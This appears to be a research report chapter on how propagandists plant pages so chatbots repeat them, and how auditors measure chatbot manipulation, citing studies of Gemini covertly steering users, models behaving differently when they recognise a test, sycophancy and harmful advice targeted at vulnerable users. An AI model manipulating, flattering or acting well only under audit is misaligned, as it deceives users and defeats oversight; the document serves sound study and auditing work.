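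Domestic campaigns have also taken up AI quickly. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the American midterm elections of November 2026, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). The increase is so large mainly because the 2024 total was at most about $62,000. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The 2026 total is a poor measure of how much deception voters saw, because the uses of AI ranged from replacing stock footage to faking an opponent's speech. It is also a poor guide to whether the ads changed anyone's vote, because it only measures what campaigns paid to show them.

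Some operations may not need to persuade anyone. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, write that Russian operations now try to change what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. Jackson interviewed two Clemson researchers whose team had tracked invented stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media into Google searches. People may search for a story because they doubt it, but an AI model increasingly writes the first answer they see.

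### How a planted page gets into an answer

LLM grooming means publishing material so that language models will absorb or cite it. A planted claim can reach an answer through training or retrieval.

A model may learn a false story if thousands of pages in its training data repeat it, much as it learns other repeated claims. This method is slow because the story has no effect until the provider trains a new model. The provider can also filter out known propaganda sites before training. But taking the pages down later doesn't remove what the model has learned, and the answer contains no link showing the claim's source. The version of DeepSeek's R1 that people ran on their own computers shows that training can instil a government's talking points. DeepSeek was subject to that government's rules, however, whereas a propagandist on the open web has to get past a developer who would rather keep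 the material out.

Retrieval is easier to trace, and a page published in the morning can influence an answer that afternoon. Providers added live search partly to fix outdated answers, but The Decoder reported in 2025 that live search also led chatbots to confuse long-established newspapers with Russian propaganda sites that used similar names.

Topics with few reliable pages are the most exposed to planted claims. Suppose an assistant reads ten pages drawn at random from everything published on a topic. If there are 5,000 reliable pages and 50 planted ones, it will read an average of 0.1 planted pages, so usually none. If there are only five reliable pages and 50 planted ones, about nine of the ten will be planted. Real search engines favour trustworthy pages, which helps a lot in the first case but much less in the second, because there are so few trustworthy pages to show.

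Researchers call such a gap a data void. There can be one around an obscure village or a news event that is a few hours old. Invented events are a particular problem, because serious newspapers don't routinely report that something didn't happen.

### Citing, repeating and endorsing

An assistant cites a source when it names or links to it, repeats a claim when the claim appears in its answer, and endorses a claim when it presents the claim as true. An assistant that answers "Russian state media report that the army took the village, but nobody has confirmed this" cites the source and repeats the claim without endorsing it. Studies can therefore report very different rates for the same chatbot, depending on which of these they count.

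In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) distinguishes repeating a claim from endorsing it. GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large with questions about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers about false or contested claims, and 70% of Claude's and 71% of Mistral's repeated the claim. The models differed much more in how they treated the claims they repeated.

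| Among answers that repeated the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Cast doubt on it or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Did neither (the remainder) | 12% | 32% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all these answers that endorsed a claim, which is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. GDI chose topics it expected the models to have trouble with, so these rates don't represent ordinary use.

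One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Mistral answered yes and named the Russian Ministry of Defence as its source. Claude also reported the ministry's claim, but added that it could find no independent confirmation. When GDI asked Mistral the question eight times, the answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact, so two users who ask the same question on the same day can come away with opposite beliefs.

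Claude opened more Russian state-aligned sites than Mistral did but endorsed fewer of their claims. Counting only the sites each model consulted would have wrongly suggested that Claude endorsed more. Links can also be missing or misleading. Claude sometimes searched in a way that produced no citations, so GDI had to infer its sources from the text of its answers. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) mentions a study of Google's AI Overviews in which the cited pages did not support about 11% of the factual claims.

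### The dispute over the Pravda network

Much of the concern about LLM grooming comes from one network of websites that mostly repackage pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed the network in February 2024, according to EUvsDisinfo. Researchers later named it the Pravda network, after the Russian word for truth. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

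Riddle describes an investigation by the American Sunlight Project, a research group, which found that the network had almost no genuine visitors or social media followers and concluded that its main purpose was to feed propaganda into AI systems. That is a reasonable guess, since it would explain why the network publishes millions of articles that hardly anyone reads. Another possible explanation is that people who run influence operations have to show results to their superiors, as the Dark Clark reports illustrate, and an article count is an easy result to show.

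In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. The finding was widely cited as evidence that the grooming was working.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply published that October in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, reports a small audit in which popular chatbots only occasionally referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. It attributes these references to a lack of credible information and finds little evidence that manipulation caused them. The paper describes the audit as preliminary and narrow, so the results can't rule out grooming on other topics or in other languages.

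The two results conflict less than they seem to. NewsGuard asked about claims that the network was known to spread, so it tested how chatbots answer the worst questions. Its results are little guide to how often users encounter such claims, because few people ask about them. The two explanations also overlap, because a propagandist can exploit a data void by filling it with false pages, which chatbots then repeat for lack of better sources.

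The two explanations call for different remedies. If planted pages crowd out good ones, providers can block the sites that host them. If there are no good pages, blocking leaves the assistant with no source or another bad one. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, according to The Decoder, it began using the network's posts on VK, a Russian social platform. GDI tried blocking 191 sites when testing Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the blocklist, and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of the 34. The sample is too small to detect a modest benefit, but the result suggests that removing bad sources does less than one might hope.

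Supplying good sources may help more. In research by Morgan Wack and colleagues, which Abu-Fadel describes, models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of those that none had. The fact-checks may not explain all of the difference, because fact-checkers tend to pick prominent stories that other outlets also cover. The researchers also found tentative signs that corrections in the training data influence later answers.

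A test from August 2026 suggests that chatbots now handle most of this propaganda fairly well. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and NPR put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the narrative about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers (7%). In 18 of 120 searches (15%), the relevant links on the first page of results offered only false information.

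The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries were mostly right, while Microsoft's Bing showed one for fewer than half of the questions, and most of its summaries were wrong. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many supposed failures still gave useful context. The 7% isn't directly comparable with NewsGuard's 33%, because the narratives and the scoring differed. But in August 2025 the top models still spread false claims about the news 35% of the time (NewsGuard, 2025), so some real improvement seems likely.

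### What assistants told Latvia's voters

The largest study of the subject, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), examined which sources assistants cite when nobody is trying to trick them with a false claim. It analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a NATO-accredited research centre, published the study in November 2026.

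The language of the question made a very large difference.

| Language | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences |
|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% |
| English | 9.8% |
| Latvian | 4.0% |

A Russian-speaking voter was therefore almost nine times as likely as a Latvian-speaking one to receive such an answer. The answers were generally factual but rarely mentioned a source's ties to a state. As the persuasion experiments showed, accurate facts can mislead someone who doesn't know that an interested party chose them.

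Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how assistants choose sources in Russian, and they found little sign of a coordinated effort to groom them. Hostile citations did not rise before the vote, though they would be expected to if a campaign had targeted it. This is weak evidence by itself, because a network that publishes thousands of articles every day would also produce a steady number of citations. The breakdown of sources is more convincing, because the covert Pravda network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations, and openly Russian state media and institutions supplied most of the rest. If that share also holds for the Russian answers, and each hostile answer contains one hostile citation, only about one Russian answer in 300 cited Pravda. State media publish in Russian for human readers, and an assistant that searches the Russian-language web will find them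 whether or not anyone is trying to groom it.

The study can't rule out grooming through training, because that would leave no citations to count. Still, its conclusion carries some weight because it comes from a NATO-accredited centre, which might be expected to find a Russian plot if the data supported one.

Hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where an assistant should have had plenty of alternatives, and the data-void explanation does not easily account for this. Data voids may explain why assistants sometimes repeat false claims, while a poor choice among many available sources may explain why they cite state media in otherwise correct answers. Alternatively, a topic that is well documented overall may have little independent coverage in Russian.

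During Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited hostile sources. This suggests that the problem extends beyond Latvia, although Latvia's higher figure fits with Russia's long effort to influence Russian speakers there.

The choice among western European languages seems to matter much less. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, many of them under EU sanctions. According to ISD's *Talking Points*, such sources appeared in 12 of 60 results each for Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 each for German and French, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The topic mattered more, since questions about peace talks produced twice as many of these citations as questions about refugees.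 Questions slanted in Russia's favour also produced more of them, so people who already lean towards the Kremlin's view are probably more likely to have it confirmed.

Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported in July that researchers had found chatbots still citing sanctioned outlets. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) describes an earlier test in Latvia that put four questions containing Kremlin messages to the free versions of five chatbots. Four of the chatbots referred to Russian-funded or Kremlin-friendly sites. Four questions are too few to rank the products, but the result agrees with the larger studies. These citation counts don't show how often the chatbots endorsed a false claim, and the Latvian election study suggests that they do so much less often than they cite such sites.

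### The false accusation against James Talarico

Chatbots have the most trouble with a story in its first hours. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared online, falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Midterms* reports that Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, the operation behind the Zelenskyy stories. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) notes that Storm-1516 has been publicly attributed to Russia's military intelligence.

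The next morning, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. Since no provider retrains and releases a model overnight, the tools almost certainly got the claim from material they retrieved that day.

NewsGuard's question also shows how hard it can be to separate repeating a claim from endorsing it. Someone had accused him in a fake video, so "Yes, he has been accused" is literally true but leaves the reader with a false belief. An adequate answer would have said that the only known source was an unverified, anonymous video.

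This result is consistent with the good scores in NPR's test two months earlier, because that test used stories from December 2025 to July 2026, and journalists had had time to investigate most of them by August. A fake video creates a data void and prompts people to search for its subject before any rebuttal exists. In the debunking experiments after the attempt on Donald Trump's life, a chatbot coped with a similar lack of facts by asking questions and pointing out what nobody yet knew. The tools that NewsGuard tested did not use this technique.

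It is unclear whether the people behind the video were targeting chatbots. They had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024, and the video reached a large audience without help from AI search. Nobody has published how many people asked an assistant about it. If 1% of viewers did, that would be 8,500 people, all of whom had already seen the accusation. An assistant's confirmation might still persuade them more than an anonymous post, because they may have asked it to check whether the post was true.

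Shortly before the midterms, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that American officials were worried foreign rivals might deliberately groom chatbots to make disinformation in AI-assisted searches look more legitimate.

### Institutes made for machines to read

Governments friendly to the United States are apparently trying to influence chatbots as well. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a sham American think tank called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which a marketing company set up on behalf of Israel's government. In just over a week, the institute put out more than 100 reports without naming the author of any of them. Few people could read reports at that rate, so it seems fairly clear that they were meant to influence search engines and AI assistants.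 This doesn't show that any assistant changed its answers.

Russian operators have also favoured posing as think tanks. Besides the Social Research Center, they promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" based in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Lautman adds that the institute published copied research and credited articles to researchers who hadn't written them. A think tank's name impresses human readers too, so the disguise alone doesn't show that the operators were targeting chatbots.

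Trying to change what chatbots answer is not wrong in itself. A candidate might post her policies in plain language on her own website, partly so that chatbots will quote them accurately, which is much like sending leaflets to newspapers. If the chatbot names her site as the source, the user knows whose view it is and can allow for that. When the source is a fake institute, even a correct citation doesn't protect the user, because the institute's name misleads them about whose view it is.

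## Which measurable signs would reveal exploitation

Anyone can count how often an assistant cites Russian state media, but paid promotion and targeted flattery are harder to detect from outside. Studies of these practices measure four different things: how often the model behaves manipulatively, how much this changes what users believe or do, what share of users encounter it (the exposure rate), and how much the provider or a sponsor gains.

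Suppose a travel chatbot has a deal with an insurer. A tenth of its users ask about flights, and it pushes the insurance on 40% of them, so the exposure rate is 4%. The pitch raises the share of these users who buy from 5% to 8%, and the insurer pays the provider $12 per sale. Among a million users, 40,000 get the pitch, 1,200 buy insurance because of it, and the provider earns an extra $14,400. A study of the chatbot's replies to users asking about flights would report a pitch rate of 40%, which looks alarming, while a survey of all users would report that sales rose by 0.12 percentage points, which looks negligible. Both figures would be correct, but neither would measure whether the insurance was worth its price.

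### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured behaviour and effect separately in nine experiments with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100 by rating a policy, dividing an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or choosing between two food supplements, depending on the subject. Most then had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of moving them in one direction. One version was told to use specific manipulative tactics, while the other was given only the goal and told not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, everyone gave their view again and could use part of their bonus payment to act on it, by donating to a campaign,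 investing in their chosen strategy or paying for a trial of the supplement. At the end, participants learned that the campaigns and products were fictitious.

The team measured behaviour by having a language model check the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, maligning a group of people, and making users doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate. The version given only the hidden goal still used at least one in 8.8% of its replies, even though it was told not to deceive.

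The effects on people followed a different pattern. The percentages below come from the study's published counts, and the rows on switching include only people who started on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards.

| Outcome | Chatbot told to manipulate | Chatbot with only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
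| Finance: switched funds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: switched supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In finance and policy, the chatbots changed many more minds than the cards did. In health, the version with only the goal did no better than the cards, and the differences in donations and supplement trials could be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which look larger than ratios of the shares of people who switched. With the manipulative chatbot, 327 people switched funds and 175 did not, compared with 153 and 282 for the cards. The odds ratio is 3.44, but the share of people who switched didn't quite double.

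Using more manipulative cues did not clearly increase a chatbot's effect on people. In the policy conversations, the share of replies with these cues more than tripled when the chatbot was told to manipulate, but no outcome differed significantly. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the media. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may appeal to fear because someone is already resisting.

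Manipulation may still work. The team counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked the judge's accuracy only there. In health, the chatbot told to manipulate got significantly more people to switch than the other version did, and in finance it was significantly better at strengthening views that people already held. If the instruction also raised the number of cues in health and finance, those cues may have helped. The study shows that a count of cues is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on people.

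Its results from India differed from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit money on health and policy, although fewer of them became more convinced. These comparisons pooled the different conditions, so they show that people in India responded differently overall, but not whether the chatbot added more or less to the effect of the cards there. The policies, funds and bonus amounts also differed between countries.

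The cards were also slanted, so the study measures how much more a slanted chatbot persuades people than slanted text does. The health cards were presented as focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive, which partly explains the chatbots' weak results on that topic. The outcomes measure persuasion, including cases where a sound argument changed someone's mind, and the experiment could not ethically have tested whether people came to real harm.

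### Signs to look for in a product

An auditor who suspects a particular product can look for more specific signs. Each sign depends on a comparison and can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Comparison that shows it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rises, but so does later regret | Ratings given at once and ratings by the same users weeks later, before and after an update | Users have begun to bring harder decisions, which go wrong more often |
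| Vulnerable and independent users get different advice | The same question from two profiles that differ in one detail | Good advice takes account of a person's situation |
| The chatbot appeals to users not to leave | Replies to the same goodbyes from different apps, or from two versions of one app | The chatbot is playing a character, or the user has left a task unfinished |
| Users choose sponsored items more often when the sponsor is present | The same request with the sponsorship switched on and off | The deal came with a discount or better product information |
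| Political remarks appear unprompted | How often one issue comes up in conversations about other subjects, compared with similar issues or earlier weeks | The issue is in the news or bears on the question |
| Mirrored political questions get unequal answers | The same request about each party or side | The facts about the two sides differ |
| Sources differ by language | The same question in each language | Few independent outlets publish in that language |

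An auditor can often rule out an innocent explanation for a suspicious answer by changing one more condition and asking again. If a chatbot recommends a sponsored laptop, the auditor can move the sponsorship to a rival laptop. If the recommendation moves too, the first laptop's quality doesn't explain it. With political questions, one pair of answers that favors a candidate is weak evidence of bias, because the other candidate may have a criminal record. A consistent tilt across a hundred pairs, including many where the facts are comparable, is much stronger evidence.

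Measuring whether a chatbot exploits vulnerable users requires judging its advice to them as well as comparing it with the advice other users get. A chatbot should answer a recovering gambler differently from someone planning a weekend in Las Vegas, so a difference alone does not show exploitation. One solution is to show both answers to experienced counsellors, along with each user's circumstances, and ask whether each answer serves the user who received it. The counsellors should not know which product or version produced the answers.

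These signs are more convincing when their timing matches a financial arrangement. If a chatbot starts to praise a hotel chain in the week a commission deal begins and stops when the deal ends, the timing connects the praise to someone's gain. The connection can still be unintended, since a model may learn from its training or instructions to favour a sponsor without anyone asking it to disparage competitors.

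An auditor who checks many signs will get false alarms. If each of the seven signs independently has a 5% chance of appearing by accident, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^7$, or about 30%. The auditor can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which comparison matters most and retesting any surprising result with new questions.

### How many conversations an audit needs

Harm to a small group is easy to miss. In the training experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to give harmful advice to only the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. If an auditor creates $n$ test users at random from the same population, the chance that at least one belongs to this group is

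$$1 - 0.98^{\,n}$$

If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor must sample 149 users at random for a 95% chance of including at least one vulnerable user. Detecting harmful advice can take more tests. If the model gives vulnerable users harmful advice only half the time, each random test has a 1% chance of exposing it, and the auditor needs 299 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. A single bad answer could also be an ordinary mistake. To collect 50 conversations with vulnerable users, the auditor would need about 2,500 random ones.

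Oversampling vulnerable users takes far fewer conversations than sampling users at random. An auditor can write 50 vulnerable profiles and 50 matching ones without the vulnerability, and compare the answers after only 100 conversations. The auditor then has to weight the result by how common such users are, or it will greatly exaggerate the average risk. Oversampling also works only if the auditor guesses which details affect the model's answers. An auditor whose profiles mention only loneliness will miss a model that reacts to bad spelling or to messages sent at three in the morning.

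Small commercial biases require much larger samples. Suppose that a chatbot recommends a certain brand in 20% of answers without a sponsorship deal and 25% with one. The usual standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and to require an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The number of answers needed in each group is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\big(0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.75\big)}{(0.25 - 0.20)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

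The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the answers vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the difference to be detected, so detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. Detecting a jump from 20% to 40% would take about 80 answers per group, while detecting a rise from 20% to 21% would take more than 25,000.

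The formula assumes that the answers are independent. An auditor who asks ten questions 109 times each gets 1,090 answers, but learns mostly about those ten questions. Sending many different requests, each to both versions, is better. Even then, a provider with millions of users can profit from a bias of one percentage point, which few outsiders could afford to detect.

### What dark-pattern benchmarks measure

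Benchmarks are standard sets of tests for comparing models, so auditors don't each have to design their own. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark for manipulative behaviour, tested 14 models, all now old, with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. Language models judged the replies and found a dark pattern in 48% of them on average, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

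The prompts were meant to bring out bad behaviour, so the 48% is a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary conversations. The figure also combines very different behaviours. The benchmark counts attempts to befriend the user (77%) and changes to the meaning of a text that the user wanted summarised or rephrased (79%), but also willingness to write harmful material on request (55%), which need not manipulate the user. Sycophancy appeared in only 13% of replies. Cheng and colleagues later found much more of it by asking whether models endorsed what a user had done, so the result depends heavily on the definition and the questions.

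DarkBench also uses a single message and reply, so it can't detect a chatbot that becomes possessive after an hour. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses longer conversations. It turns criteria from 26 benchmarks into 809 measures of good or bad behaviour and tests ten leading models in 48,540 simulated conversations of six turns. Each scenario has a teenage and an adult version, so researchers can check whether a model treats teenagers and adults differently. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for it, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harm.

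Here too the simulated users put pressure on the model, so the 47% figure doesn't measure how often leading chatbots harm people in ordinary conversations. The test works out to six conversations per measure for each model, which is enough to compare models broadly but far too few to establish how one model behaves on one measure. Six turns is also short compared with the weeks of conversation that preceded some of the worst reported cases.

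Neither benchmark tests a complete product. Kran and colleagues note that they could not systematically test the private system prompts providers use in their chatbots. A model may behave worse than its score suggests if the system prompt tells it to sell, or better if the prompt is careful. Benchmark results are therefore best for comparing models or checking whether an update has made one worse.

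### When the AI judge is wrong

All these studies depend on language models as judges to assess thousands of replies, and the judges make mistakes. Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly than most. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples chosen by experts. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with two human raters only 57.3% of the time.

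The human raters may have been wrong in some of those cases. When experts labelled a small number of the hard examples, their agreement with the AI judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the ordinary raters was slightly below 0. So borderline cases may have no settled answer, since the line between an appeal to fear and a fair warning is partly a matter of opinion.

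In ImpactBench, the majority of human experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Because each verdict is either yes or no, raters can often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, was 0.667, which is two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That is respectable, but the judge's errors could still be larger than the differences between many models.

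False alarms are a particular problem when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and that a judge catches 94% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others. In 10,000 replies, it will flag 94 manipulative ones and 198 others, so two thirds of its flags will be false and the measured rate will be 2.9%. If the true rate then doubles to 2%, the measured rate will rise by only about a third, to 3.8%, so the auditor will see an increase but badly underestimate it.

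A judge can also perform worse in use than in testing. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) built *AI Watchdog*, a tool that looks for dark patterns while someone chats. The model they chose, the best of nine, matched the planned dark patterns 92% of the time in testing but about 80% in the experiment. The tool also flagged roughly a quarter of the replies that were meant to be innocent, although human coders found a dark pattern in only 2% of a sample of these.

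Some AI judges may rate models from their own company too favourably. In DarkBench, the Gemini judge rated Gemini models as less biased towards Google's products than the Claude and GPT judges did. Using judges from several companies reduces this problem. So does having people check a random sample of replies, including ones the judge did not flag, because checking only flagged replies cannot show what the judge missed. Changing the judge also considerably changed the results of Maier and colleagues' study of sponsored flights, so an audit that reports only one judge's figure looks more precise than it is.

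### When a model recognises a test

Even with a perfect judge, an audit would miss exploitation that occurs only outside tests. Signs of a test, such as an invented company or a suspiciously tidy dilemma, could change a model's behaviour, just as signs of a vulnerable user did in the training experiments. The model might then behave well in the audit and badly with customers.

Simulated users can distort results even when the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Gemini, when told to manipulate, used manipulative cues in 64.5% of replies to simulated users and 30.3% of replies to real people. When given only the goal, it used them in 22.3% and 8.8% of replies, respectively. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how simulated and real participants converse. Here the simulation made the model look worse, whereas a model that recognised a test and behaved well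 would look better than it is.

An auditor can make tests harder for a chatbot to recognise by basing them on real conversations, with the users' permission, and by including typing errors and changes of subject. If a model writes out its reasoning, the auditor can search for remarks about being tested, though a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The most useful check is to compare test results with a sample of real use. If a chatbot often flatters users in ordinary conversations but never does so in tests, the tests are failing to detect the flattery.

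A provider could also identify auditors, because accounts that send hundreds of similar questions from one address are easy to spot, and show them a less exploitative version of the product. Auditors therefore have reason to spread their questions over many ordinary-looking accounts, or to recruit real users who agree to share their conversations.

### What real conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two outside institutions, is the largest study of this kind. The study used Claude models to rate the potential for disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A conversation had this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot.

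Severe cases were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, such as when Claude agreed that secret agents were following them. Roughly one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. The risk depended strongly on the subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. An average over all conversations therefore understates the risk for the subjects where people are most exposed, as does a random sample of test users.

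This sample has an advantage over the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied because it isn't drawn from people who had already reported harm. But disempowerment can occur without exploitation. Many users asked Claude to write their messages to a partner or to decide who was right in a quarrel, and nothing in the data shows that Anthropic gained when Claude complied. The study measures the model's behaviour and the exposure rate well, but it measures the effect on users only partly and doesn't measure the provider's benefit.

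It does include user ratings for a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations. Those with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regretting it, for instance by saying that a message they had sent "wasn't me", but above average when they had adopted a false belief and apparently still held it. Ratings seem to fall only once people notice that something has gone wrong.

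This differs slightly from the first sign in the table because it counts only regret expressed in the same conversation as the advice. Someone who regrets a breakup two months later is unlikely to go back and tell the chatbot. The ratings also can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

The rated conversations contained more potential for disempowerment over time, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New Claude models released shortly before are an obvious possible cause, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started to leave ratings. Sharma and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, and a trend without a comparison group is weak evidence for any one of them.

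In their study, more than 95% of Claude's ratings came within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" rating counted as close enough to "severe". That is a loose standard for estimating something that happens in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Claude was also rating conversations with Claude, which matters given what Kran and colleagues found about Gemini.

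### Why users' reports are weak evidence

Asking users whether a chatbot has manipulated them seems simpler than the other methods. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people recognise manipulation. Its 34 participants, aged 18 to 29, saw eleven pairs of chatbot answers. Only one answer in each pair contained a dark pattern, and the interviewer asked whether anything in them felt manipulative or deceptive.

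| Dark pattern | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Sexual or romantic role-play (with a 14-year-old) | 31 of 34 |
| Promotion of particular brands | 31 of 34 |
| Posing as a licensed counsellor | 29 of 34 |
| Needlessly long answers | 19 of 34 |
| Excessive flattery | 17 of 34 |
| Hiding where the material came from | 15 of 34 |

Participants often missed behaviour that resembled good service, though they noticed when a chatbot broke an obvious rule. In one scenario, a chatbot praised a user for giving up their medication, and one participant found the reply "heart-warming". The paper gives an overall recognition rate of 82.9%, but it also reports that participants noticed an average of about 7.5 of the 11 patterns, or about 68%. The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer explained the pattern.

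Both figures are probably too high for ordinary use. The participants saw a clean answer beside the manipulative one, were not trying to get anything done, and had an interviewer asking about deception. Even when they recognised a dark pattern, they still preferred that answer in 18.4% of cases. The exact percentages are uncertain because the sample was 34 young and mostly well-educated people. Their knowledge of AI may not matter much, though, since participants who rated their own knowledge higher were not consistently better at noticing dark patterns.

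People noticed much less during a live conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 Americans plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot instructed to use a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 replies. Participants could flag any suspicious message by clicking an icon, but 80% flagged none of the ten. Some may have noticed and not bothered to click. But when asked afterwards how present dark patterns had been, participants gave answers near the middle of the scale, which doesn't suggest that many had noticed them.

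How often participants flagged a tactic was also a poor guide to how often they followed the suggestions that came with it. They flagged 4% of the flattering messages and followed 77% of the accompanying suggestions. They flagged 14% of the messages in which the chatbot claimed human memories or sensations, and still followed 73% of the suggestions. The experiment had no version that made the same suggestions without the tactics, so it can't show how many people would have followed them anyway. But participants who trusted AI more tended to follow more suggestions and report fewer dark patterns. If that holds more widely, surveys will get the fewest reports of dark patterns from the users whom chatbots influence most.

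In the earlier experiments, too, fewer than a quarter of people noticed that a chatbot was pushing sponsored books, and eight weeks of stealth persuasion made users only slightly more likely to sense bias. A fall in complaints could therefore mean that a provider has stopped manipulating people or that it has become better at it.

User reports are still useful for finding things to investigate. They exposed the sycophantic update to GPT-4o and Grok's remarks about South Africa within days. Many similar complaints are good evidence that something has changed, but a lack of complaints is very weak evidence that nothing has.

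### What only the provider can see

Outsiders can observe a chatbot's replies and test their effects on recruited participants. They usually can't measure the exposure rate, because they don't know who uses the product or what those users ask. They also can't see what the provider earns from a particular behaviour, beyond the prices and commissions it publishes.

A provider can run an A/B test to compare ratings, return visits, purchases and complaints under two versions of a chatbot, with samples large enough to detect a difference of a fraction of a percentage point. It can also follow the same users for months. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a user who relied on Claude in one conversation was more dependent a month later.

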